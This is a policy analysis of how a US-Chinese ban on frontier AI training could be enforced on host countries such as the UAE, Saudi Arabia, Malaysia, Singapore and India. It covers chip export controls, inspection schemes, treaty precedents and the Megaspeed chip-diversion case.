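The United States has already made both Gulf states wait for chips. The first large approvals came two years after the 2023 license rule, and G42's share of them was only about 7% of the UAE's reported yearly quota. The UAE then waited until July 2026 for its new status, 14 months after agreeing on a framework with the United States. Some of this was ordinary bureaucratic delay rather than deliberate punishment. Even so, the two Gulf governments, which are among the world's richest, could not buy enough good chips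 elsewhere in the meantime.

G42's break with Huawei is better evidence that the pressure works. In December 2021 the UAE suspended talks on buying American F-35s, among the world's most advanced fighter jets, partly because Washington wanted Huawei's equipment removed from Emirati telephone networks. Two years later, when American chips were at stake, G42 promised to phase out Chinese hardware, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in the company. The comparison isn't exact, because G42 was giving up less than a national telephone system, but the UAE accepted a condition for chips that it had resisted for the jets.

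Trump has also threatened projects that his administration helped. On 20 November 2026 he said American companies building data centers abroad would face "a tremendous tax", according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. He admitted he had not yet told his staff. IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) explains that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax and that Trump named no law that would let him impose one alone. The Supreme Court has also ruled that he can't use an important emergency-powers law to impose tariffs.

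A tax like this could make a ban harder to enforce. If it drove OpenAI and Microsoft out of Abu Dhabi, the UAE would lose their business whether or not it obeyed the ban, so it would have less to fear from being caught breaking it. To keep its leverage, Washington would have to avoid driving out lawful business.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from 3 January 2027. *5 high-profile Trump allies facing scrutiny from Democrats* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the incoming chairman of the House oversight committee has already told 12 recipients to preserve records, some of them about the Trump family's alleged conflicts of interest. *Trump family took billions from Arab monarchies* (Tehran Times, 2026), an Iranian newspaper's summary of a Washington Post report, says Democrats have also told the Saudi, Emirati and Qatari governments that they may lose standing in Washington if they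 refuse to cooperate. An Iranian newspaper has reasons to favor this story, but the investigations are real.

Hancock reports that Congress has limited direct power over chip exports because the executive branch grants the licenses. Changing the law would require the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that he doesn't expect a full reversal, because of a "lock-in effect" between the Gulf and the big American cloud companies. The investigators are also looking for corruption, which has little to do with training limits. Their work makes the UAE's privileges less secure but doesn't make Washington much more likely to enforce a ban.

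### How a government committed to a ban would weigh the cost

All this evidence comes from administrations that wanted to sell AI chips and had no plan to stop training. A president who signed a ban would already have ordered American companies to give up their most ambitious work. That would be a far greater loss than losing Gulf customers, so the government would probably accept losing those customers too.

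A simple comparison shows how strong its motive could be. It should cut off a host if

q × D > K

Here q is the chance that the cut-off would prevent a catastrophe, D is the damage the catastrophe would do and K is what the cut-off would cost the United States. Stargate UAE would cost $37.9 billion and hold about 500,000 chips, which is the UAE's reported yearly quota, so lost sales would be at most $38 billion a year. Adding all $140 billion of promised Emirati investment makes K $178 billion. That overstates K, because an investor gets something in return for the money and could withhold only what it would really have spent. If D were one year of the world's economic output, roughly $115 trillion, q would have to be above 0.15%, or about one in 650, for the expected benefit to exceed K.

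MIRI's researchers think superintelligence would be far more dangerous than that, but most violations would not produce superintelligence. If a host trained a model slightly above the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, q would be close to zero, and Washington would be weighing its relations with a military partner against a technical breach. The host could go a little further the next year, and the year after. A threat to cut off all chips is therefore less convincing against the small steps that lead to superintelligence than against an outright attempt to build it.

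The United States faced this problem with Pakistan's nuclear program. From 1985, American law allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that the country had no nuclear explosive device. Pakistan was helping to arm the fighters opposing Soviet troops in Afghanistan, and Presidents Reagan and Bush made the certification every year through 1989, despite mounting evidence of a weapons program. Bush refused in 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, and by then Pakistan could probably build a bomb.

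The parties could make enforcement less dependent on one president's willingness to act. They could agree in advance that small violations bring small penalties, such as a three-month pause in chip deliveries, which Washington could impose on a friendly country without causing a crisis. They could also require a new certificate from the inspectors before each delivery. Without one, the chips would stop without anyone having to vote for a punishment. Under the MIRI draft, Washington or Beijing could veto the inspectors' decisions, so the treaty would have to say that a veto could not replace a missing certificate. But either power could then punish a country it disliked by delaying that country's certificate, and hosts would want protection against that.

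### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The chip-supplying countries could coordinate a cut-off through Pax Silica, an American-led group launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. By mid-2026 it included 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The UAE and Qatar belong to it, as do Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which supply essential parts or machines. Saudi Arabia is not on the member list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), so it would have less say in any supply rules the group wrote.

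On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other members of Pax Silica, including the UAE and Qatar, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. The signatories agree that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is "a shared endeavor" and plan to set up working groups, with supply chains and security among the proposed subjects. They define sensitive technologies partly by the risks of "unauthorized transfer or misuse", which a government could read as covering chips used for banned training. But the declaration sets no limits on training and no penalties, and critics call Pax Silica as a whole unfocused and non-binding.

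The group's stated purpose would also make a cut-off awkward. The State Department said at the launch that it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who could exploit it to apply pressure, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the group, complained to the Hudson Institute that opponents were using dependency "as a leash". He did not mean the United States, but Emirati officials could cite his remark if Washington threatened to cut off their supply of Nvidia chips.

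China is outside Pax Silica, and its foreign ministry responded to the group's declaration by criticizing closed and exclusive groupings. A US-Chinese ban would therefore need its own institutions. Pax Silica could still help the United States get Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands to stop shipments on the same day, while China dealt with Huawei.

### Why other treaties attracted members

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), is probably the best model for combining threats with rewards. From 1990 parties could not import CFCs from non-parties, and later rules also banned exports to non-parties and imports of some products containing CFCs. Members could exempt a non-party if they agreed that it was obeying the limits anyway. A similar provision would suit a Gulf state willing to accept inspection but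 not to sign a US-Chinese treaty.

Poorer countries received an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 the parties created a fund to pay the added cost of switching to other chemicals. It began with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined, and both had by 1992. South Korea, which needed little help but could not ignore its export markets, also joined in 1992, and the trade limits seem to have been a major reason. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

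The economist Scott Barrett explains this success in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). No one can force a sovereign state to sign a treaty, so a treaty has to make each country better off inside than outside. Trade limits do this better as more countries join, because outsiders lose access to more of their market. Once enough countries have joined, the rest want to join too. Payments bring in countries that would otherwise lose by joining, and they make the trade limits look less like bullying.

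Barrett also explains why countries believed the trade threat. Members that kept trading with outsiders risked CFC production moving abroad, which would have hurt their own companies without protecting the ozone layer. They therefore had good reason to stop the trade even if doing so persuaded no outsider to join. A chip cut-off has the same advantage, because it limits what a host can train as well as punishing it. A freeze on Emirati bank accounts would punish the UAE without reducing its computing power.

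With AI, the turning point would come much earlier. CFCs had many buyers and sellers, so a large part of the world had to join before outsiders felt the loss. A Gulf state would lose nearly all its future supply of AI chips as soon as the United States and China agreed to stop selling them. The number of other members would matter less than whether those two could be trusted to keep that agreement.

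A ban on AI training would require a much bigger sacrifice than cutting CFCs did. Chemical companies were already developing substitutes for CFCs, and in 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting them would cost the country about $21 billion and yield about $1.4 trillion in benefits, even if no other country acted. There is no substitute for a more capable AI model, and a Gulf government that doubts the danger would see only the sacrifice.

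The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons offered technology instead of money. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognized their right to civilian nuclear power and committed members with the technology to share it. It also required all members to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Nearly every country joined, which suggests that the terms were attractive, though many members had never wanted a bomb.

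North Korea shows how both sides can break such a bargain. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 after the Soviet Union promised it power reactors, which never arrived. It then made plutonium in its own reactor and announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. A Gulf state would want its reward soon after joining the ban, and the other parties would want to stop it from taking the reward and then leaving.

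### Guaranteed chips for inference

The most attractive offer to a Gulf host would be a reliable supply of chips for running existing models. It would protect the lawful income that makes the host reluctant to cheat and ease the fear that Washington might use the ban as an excuse to stop deliveries over an unrelated dispute.

The International Atomic Energy Agency runs a fuel bank in Kazakhstan that holds enough low-enriched uranium to load one large power reactor, for a country that loses its normal supply for political reasons. The UAE and Kuwait each gave $10 million toward it. The parties to an AI ban could keep a similar reserve of chips in a neutral country and release them if inspectors found that a supplier had cut off a host that had complied with the ban.

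A chip reserve would be more expensive than a uranium reserve. Epoch AI's figure for Stargate UAE works out to about $76,000 per chip, including the building and equipment, so a reserve of 35,000 chips would cost up to $2.7 billion. Unlike uranium, chips also lose value quickly when better ones become available. The parties could deal with this by selling and replacing the oldest chips each year, or by giving the host a legal right to another supplier's output.

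The larger problem is that chips good enough for inference can also train. Suppose the parties wanted a host to need at least a year to repeat the training of Grok 4 if it broke its promise. Since 35,000 GB300s could do it in 165 days, the host could have only about 16,000:

35,000 × 165 ÷ 365 ≈ 15,800

That many chips would use about 32 MW, less than a sixth of the first part of Stargate UAE. The UAE would be unlikely to join for so few chips, so the parties could not rely on keeping the number small for safety. They could supply chips in small groups with slow links between them, as Scher and colleagues suggest for inference sites, and deliver them every few months instead of all at once. They would also need a longer notice period for withdrawal than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's three months. With three months' notice, a host with 100,000 chips could announce its withdrawal, start training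 the same day and finish a copy of Grok 4 before the notice period ended.

### Monitored sites on Gulf soil

The parties could ask hosts to send all their large AI clusters to the United States or China, but no Gulf government would accept that after spending so much on its own clusters. Letting hosts keep their clusters and have them inspected would be easier to negotiate, and inspections would cost little by comparison with revenue. At the $9.50 an hour that Nebius charged for a similar chip in October, 100,000 chips would bring in $8.3 billion a year. If inspecting that site cost $50 million a year, which is only a guess, the expense would equal about 0.6% of that revenue.

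Hosts would have reason to worry about spying. In the 1990s American intelligence used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to listen to Iraqi communications. Inspectors in Abu Dhabi would work near machines that hold the records of banks and ministries. The parties could limit inspectors to agreed measurements, such as power use and traffic between chips, and let Emirati engineers check the inspectors' equipment before installation.

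The United States might find this term harder to accept than the UAE would. Washington has spent years trying to keep Chinese companies away from G42's chips, and the MIRI draft would send Chinese inspectors into the building. American companies would demand that those inspectors not see any of their models or methods. Inspectors from neutral countries could do much of the inspecting if both powers trusted them.

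A host might also expel the inspectors once it had enough chips, as North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in 2002. Inspection would then have served mainly as a warning. The warning would still be useful if chip deliveries stopped automatically the same day, but the host would keep the chips it had already installed.

### Payment for idle chips

Inspectors might order a host to switch off machines they could not monitor well enough, and the host would then want compensation. The Montreal fund is a possible model for paying it, but the sums would be very different. That fund has spent roughly $4 billion over more than three decades. The table compares the lower and higher rental prices that GPUTable and Nebius gave in late 2026 with the cost of buying the chips.

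| Form of payment | 35,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One year's rent at $4.31 an hour | $1.3 billion | $3.8 billion |
| One year's rent at $9.50 an hour | $2.9 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Purchase at $76,000 per chip | $2.7 billion | $7.6 billion |

Paying a host to leave its chips idle would be a bad bargain, because after one or two years it would cost as much as buying the chips, and the host would still have them. If the parties bought the chips, they could remove them or use them at a site that inspectors could monitor. The price in the table is a maximum, because it includes buildings and power equipment that the host could keep.

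Any payment could also encourage people to create more of what the parties want to remove. Under a UN climate program, factories in China and India earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a refrigerant. The legal scholar Michael Wara estimated in *Nature* in 2007 that the credits would be worth €4.7 billion, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Critics accused some factories of making extra refrigerant to have more gas to destroy. A host could similarly buy cheap old chips and demand payment for switching them off. To prevent this, the parties would have to limit payment to chips on a register that closed before they announced the scheme, and pay no more than the chips' current value.

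The Montreal fund also paid poorer countries, whereas the Gulf states are rich. American voters would dislike sending billions of dollars to a company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon, especially after the World Liberty investigations. Extra deliveries of monitored inference chips would be easier to defend than cash, and probably more useful to the host.

### Equal inspection of the great powers

A Gulf ruler who worries about status might care more about how the ban treats the United States and China than about money. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The five recognized nuclear powers have voluntarily accepted some inspections, at civilian sites they choose. If the UAE had to open every data center to inspectors while the Pentagon kept its own off limits, the ban would repeat the arrangement that many governments most resent.

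The MIRI draft applies its limits to the United States and China too, but each could block a challenge inspection of its own sites because both sit on the Executive Council, a power Saudi Arabia would not have.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a fairer rule. A member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, and the convention's 41-seat council can stop it only if three-quarters of the council's members object within 12 hours. This means no country can block an inspection on its own. The rule is untested, though, because no member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

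An AI ban could copy this rule and give host states a few seats on the council. The Montreal fund is a precedent for sharing power, since developing countries hold seven of its 14 board seats. A Gulf seat would cost little money, but Washington and Beijing would give up the complete control that the draft reserves for them. Each would fear that the other was using an Emirati or Saudi request for a challenge inspection to look inside its military data centers. Limiting how many inspections each country could request in a year would reduce harassment, and inspectors could check a secret site's power use and chip count without reading its files.

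Saudi Arabia would probably wait to see whether better terms followed, as it did with nuclear power. Washington could promise the first countries to join that they would automatically get anything it later gave to others. It would then have to extend each new concession to all of them, which would give it a reason to refuse. The UAE's nuclear agreement contains a weaker version of this promise, but the United States offered Saudi Arabia better terms anyway. A firm closing date for the chip guarantee might work better, because a country that missed it would be left with aging chips while its neighbor's data centers filled up.

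## How other host states compare

Malaysia has about 1.4 GW of data center capacity, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. JLL's October figure for the entire Middle East was roughly 1 GW. A developer seeking a site for banned training would therefore not have to choose the Gulf.

Whether the training would end up in another country depends on how much compute the country has, who operates that compute, and whether anyone but the United States would sell the country chips. It also depends on how closely the government watches data-center tenants and what else it needs from Washington and Beijing. The table compares three large hosts. India's capacity figure is from 2025 and Singapore's is a government figure from 2024, so both countries may have more capacity now.

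| | Malaysia | Singapore | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center capacity of all kinds | About 1.4 GW | More than 1.4 GW | About 1.5 GW |
| Main operators | American, Chinese, Singaporean and local companies | Mostly international companies | Indian conglomerates and American cloud companies |
| Another chip supplier | Possibly Huawei | Unlikely | Unlikely while relations with China are poor |
| Policing of tenants | No duty to name users; a disclosure law is planned | Capable police, but no duty to enforce American export rules | Largely untested |
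| Other needs | Trade and investment from both powers | Open trade and a reputation for honesty | Technology and investment, but it can resist pressure longer |

These capacities include servers without AI chips. If modern AI chips took up only a tenth of Malaysia's 1.4 GW, the country would have about 70,000 of them, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in under three months.

Larger figures for Malaysia include planned capacity. The trade minister's total of 23.5 GW is the most power that all 117 of the country's data centers could draw, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Only 55 of them are running, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026).

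### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. It began as the local arm of a Chinese video game company and had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. It then became the region's largest buyer of Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Cases against Megaspeed, the Singapore firm tied to Jensen Huang’s brief ouster*. The Chinese technology company Alibaba was one of its main customers. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary paid Megaspeed and other firms about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity, according to an unnamed source in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*.

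Renting the chips to Chinese companies was generally legal until the November 2026 rule, but moving them into China required an American license. American investigators want to know whether Megaspeed moved any without one.

Customs records obtained by Bloomberg show that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, more than half of them from the Blackwell generation. When Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's data centers in 2025, they found only a few thousand Blackwell chips. Nvidia said its staff had seen the earlier imports in the company's warehouses, but would not say whether the numbers matched. Neither Nvidia nor Bloomberg found evidence at the time that any of the chips had gone to China.

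The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2026 that some Megaspeed servers had gone to a technology company in Shanghai. In Indonesia, police acting on an FBI request found server racks that had apparently never been unpacked, but no chips. An unnamed senior official said investigators believed much of Megaspeed's hardware had passed through Indonesia to China, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026).

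No court has ruled on these claims. The US government described a criminal investigation on 16 November but announced no charges, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). A week later the Commerce Department made an administrative decision to put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. Megaspeed says it obeys the law, and Alibaba says its subsidiary never diverted controlled chips.

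Singapore's police did not find enough evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They warned her for playing down her role, and Singapore barred her from returning. The police are still investigating the company and six other people, according to Head Topics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*.

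The case would be a bad sign for a ban even if every chip stayed where it was supposed to, because the maker, the US government and three host governments had trouble establishing where tens of thousands of AI chips were. If all 136,000 chips were as fast as an H100 and in one place, they could repeat Grok 4's training in about 107 days.

Nvidia also had trouble cutting Megaspeed off. It put the company on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received more than $800 million of controlled Nvidia technology between October 2025 and February 2026. Most of it came through companies that build Nvidia's chips into servers, according to Hindustan Times. Nvidia said the Commerce Department had allowed some repair parts. The Wall Street Journal reported that the team behind Megaspeed now runs another company, Novagate Cloud, which received at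 least $300 million of Nvidia hardware in Malaysia in early 2026. Under a ban, a supplier that refused to sell to one company could easily miss a new one run by the same people, so it would have to track the chips and the people as well as company names.

### What Malaysia and Singapore could see

Malaysia's response looks more like weak enforcement than defiance. On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he could not see what law he would use to investigate Speedmatrix if it had bought the chips for its own data centers, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The next day his ministry said it was checking with customs and had not cleared the company. On 24 November, a day after the United States blacklisted seven companies, the ministry said it would tell data center operators not to host or serve any of them, according to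 The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

Malaysia's government had little information to act on. It requires no license to import AI chips, and data centers do not have to tell it who their users are. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to send American AI chips out of the country, and customs officers intercepted at least five illegal shipments of high-end chips in 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed*. But the permit system would not detect banned training on chips that stayed in Malaysia.

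Johari now plans to make data centers disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The government expects to bring a data center bill to parliament in 2027. The chip rule would cover only chips subject to American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), so operators might not have to declare Huawei chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but her office withdrew the statement soon after. A register used to enforce a ban would have to include every maker's chips.

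Even a complete count of the chips would not show what they were being used for. Many Malaysian operators only rent out space, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own machines. These operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computers, and most data center operators have confidentiality agreements with clients, according to Royce Tan, an MBSB Research analyst quoted in The Straits Times. Malaysia would need powers to question tenants directly and staff with the expertise to understand the answers.

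Singapore has a different weakness in that many companies handle their invoices there for goods that go elsewhere. It was once Nvidia's second-largest source of revenue by billing address, but less than 2% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal year 2025 came from goods shipped there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek*. Inspectors tracing chips under a ban might therefore need Singapore's business records more than access to its data centers.

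The Singaporean government says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export restrictions, although it expects companies to respect them where they apply. Prosecutors have used fraud law instead. In a case separate from Megaspeed, they charged several people with falsely telling Dell, Super Micro and Asus that a company in Singapore's Aperia Group would be the final user of servers, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026). In 2025 the home affairs minister said the servers in the investigation had gone to Malaysia, but the government had not established where they went next.

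A ban would remove some of this legal difficulty, since Singapore would be enforcing its own treaty obligation instead of an American rule. Singapore would also need better help from other governments. In November it complained that Washington had given it only "limited" assistance on AI chip cases despite repeated requests.

Neither government has much reason to protect banned training. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign investor, at about 60 billion ringgit ($14.6 billion), and China and Singapore each contributed about 38 billion ringgit. If Washington and Beijing both asked Malaysia to join a ban, refusing could damage its relations with its two most important foreign partners.

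In the main case, China would also be responsible for Chinese tenants in Malaysia, which use about half of the country's capacity, according to industry sources. Intermediaries like Megaspeed, which changed owners twice in 2023, would be harder to police.

### Why Washington singled out five countries

The US rule of November 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, according to Legal 500. Diversion means chips go to a user or country the license did not allow. BIS was not accusing these governments of hosting banned training or planning to defy the US.

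Megaspeed had subsidiaries or its headquarters in four of the five countries, all except Brazil. Its registered Thai address was a two-desk office in a shared workspace, where reporters from the news agency AFP saw little activity. Brazil may have been included because ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has been planning a large data center there.

BIS will consider each country's export controls and its cooperation with American enforcement when it decides on licenses. Buyers and users with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports on the chips' quantity, power and final destination, according to National Law Review. Analysts at the Malaysian bank Kenanga expect the exemption to shift Malaysia's industry toward American customers. That would help a US-led ban, because Washington could give orders to more of the companies using the chips.

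The new rule may affect Indonesia mainly through its planned data centers. The Australian company Firmus and DayOne of Singapore want to build a 360 MW campus in Batam with up to 170,000 chips in 2027 and 2028, according to Anews' *Indonesia raided Megaspeed subsidiary before Nvidia fiasco* (2026). If the chips were as fast as GB300s, they could repeat Grok 4's training in about 34 days. Washington can still refuse licenses for the chips unless an American company is to receive or use them.

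### India's independence

India is the host most likely to demand its own terms. It has nuclear weapons, a population of more than 1.4 billion and a large market that American technology companies want access to. It has also shown that it can withstand economic pressure. The United States raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50% in August 2025, partly because India bought Russian oil, and India kept buying it for months.

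India's AI computing capacity is still modest. The government's IndiaAI program had arranged access to about 38,000 AI chips by late 2025, and private companies were building more. If all 38,000 were as fast as H100s and worked together, a training run on them would pass the MIRI draft's limit in about 19 hours and match Grok 4's training compute in about 13 months. But the chips belonged to several companies and were at different sites, so the government could not simply order a single large run.

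India has also responded to a technology embargo by building its own equipment. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell it a powerful Cray supercomputer that could have helped weapons research. India set up a new computing center in 1988 and finished its first PARAM supercomputer in 1991, but the machine used British processors, so India still depended on a foreign supplier. It would face the same problem with AI chips, because its companies can design processors but cannot manufacture leading ones at home.

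China is unlikely to replace the United States as India's supplier. Twenty Indian soldiers died in a clash on the Chinese border in 2020, and India has kept Huawei out of its 5G networks. An American cut-off would therefore hurt India, though India's size would make Washington more reluctant to impose one.

India would have more trouble with the draft's institutions than with its limit on training. It refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it objected to rules that favored the existing nuclear powers. The AI ban would be fairer than that treaty because it would restrict American and Chinese training. But the draft would put two foreign governments in charge and send Chinese inspectors into Indian data centers. India might accept the ban if it had a permanent seat on the Executive Council and could choose inspectors from other countries. Without those concessions, it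 could plausibly stay out while promising to respect the limit.

### Norway, Kazakhstan and Brazil

Norway has cheap hydropower, cool weather and close ties to the United States. In 2025 companies announced a 230 MW site near Narvik, with 100,000 Nvidia chips planned by the end of 2026. If these were GB300s, they could match the compute used to train Grok 4 in 58 days. But Norway belongs to NATO and sells most of its exports in Europe, and its sovereign fund owns large stakes in American technology companies. It would have a lot to lose by opposing a ban that its allies supported.

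Norwegian law also gives the government a better starting point for policing the ban, because commercial data centers have had to register with the communications regulator since 2025. But the government could still miss violations. In the early 1980s, the Norwegian company Kongsberg and Japan's Toshiba Machine broke Western export controls by selling the Soviet Union equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. The sales became public only in 1987. Norway then closed the trading company involved and tightened its controls. A similar failure with AI chips could last long enough for several training runs.

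Kazakhstan is a much smaller host. In 2025 it opened a national supercomputer with Nvidia H200 chips, which it rated at two exaflops, or 2 × 10¹⁸ low-precision operations a second. The machine might pass the draft's limit in a few weeks, but would need more than 15 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. The country needs American licenses for such chips and depends on Russia and China for trade routes. It has also given up dangerous technology before, having sent about 1,400 Soviet nuclear warheads to Russia by 1995.

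Brazil might accept limits but argue about inspection. In 2004 it refused to let nuclear inspectors see all of its centrifuges, saying it wanted to protect its technology. Brazil and the inspectors then agreed on a way to check the uranium without viewing the whole machines. Inspectors of Brazilian data centers could similarly measure power and network traffic without seeing a company's models. Brazil and Argentina also inspect each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency, which might be easier to copy than inspections run from Washington and Beijing.

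### Countries that supply the chip chain

Unlike the other hosts, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands can withhold equipment or parts that chipmakers would struggle to replace. The supply chain depends on the Netherlands for lithography machines, Taiwan for factories, South Korea for memory, and Japan for chipmaking tools and many of the chemicals used to print circuits.

States such as South Korea could also host banned training themselves. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 AI chips to South Korea's government and companies, over twice the number planned for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. If South Korea took part in a cut-off, it would give up export income and accept limits on its own computing. It would therefore expect a say in how the parties used the power to cut off supplies.

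In practice these countries have mostly followed Washington. American controls in 2022 drew Japan and the Netherlands "unwillingly" into the technology contest with China, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, and both still resist some American demands. These countries have reasons to be cautious. The US government could stop production in San Diego, where ASML makes light sources for its most advanced machines. Japan and South Korea host American troops, and Taiwan relies on American weapons against a possible Chinese attack.

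China can retaliate too. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, carmakers ran short of basic chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

A supplier country also has the same problem as the United States with chips it has already delivered. If ASML stopped all deliveries, TSMC could keep making chips with its existing machines for some time. If TSMC stopped as well, American developers would still have millions of chips in their data centers. The suppliers could prevent much larger training runs in later years but might not be able to stop one that was ready to start.

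### Could middle powers lead a ban?

Some campaigners want these countries to start a ban themselves instead of waiting for the United States and China. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a proposal from the AI safety organizations Conjecture and ControlAI, calls for them to form a coalition without assuming that either country would cooperate. "Middle power" has no agreed definition, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out. Here it means a country with some international influence that cannot match the United States or China in AI.

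The agreement would come into force once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider pursued more dangerous research, members would escalate from targeted sanctions to a broad embargo and finally to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defense, on the theory that such research was equivalent to an armed attack.

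Members would agree on the red lines and penalties in advance and impose the penalties together. This would make the threat more predictable and spread any retaliation across the coalition. As more countries joined, those outside would lose more, and eventually each superpower might prefer to join and isolate its rival. The coalition could use MIRI's verification rules, but it would recruit other countries before the United States and China, while Scher and colleagues would begin with those two.

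The population requirement gives India a large role. The European Union and India together have roughly $25 trillion of annual output, or about 22% of the world total, and 1.9 billion people, or about 23%. They could bring the agreement into force alone. Without India, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would have more than enough output but only about 760 million people, less than half the number required, and adding Indonesia and Brazil would still not be enough.

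The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers cannot compel the United States to change its AI policy. In his view, any member of a coalition that tried would gain a great deal by defecting, and a politically mixed coalition would find the plan almost impossible to accept. He agrees that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage but calls using it "economically suicidal".

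Trade disputes support his point about defection. When the United States announced new tariffs in April 2025, most governments negotiated their own deals instead of retaliating together. Washington could similarly offer South Korea lower tariffs or the Netherlands better access to chips in exchange for leaving an AI coalition. Heavy penalties for leaving might help, but the remaining members would have to impose them while Washington was rewarding the country that left.

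By the proposal's own account, even complete economic isolation might fail once a superpower believed superintelligence was close. Its supporters would then have to rely on force against a nuclear-armed state, a far less credible threat than one against a Gulf data center. They have a better chance if they act before either superpower expects a decisive advantage, and if they persuade members that losing the race to the United States or China would be as bad for them as breaking with either.

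A Gulf government would have little reason to join such a coalition before the superpowers did. It would still depend on Washington for air defense and licenses, and American developers could keep training at home and would not need to move to Abu Dhabi. The coalition could threaten the Gulf government's chip supply only if Taiwan or South Korea was willing to stop deliveries over American objections.
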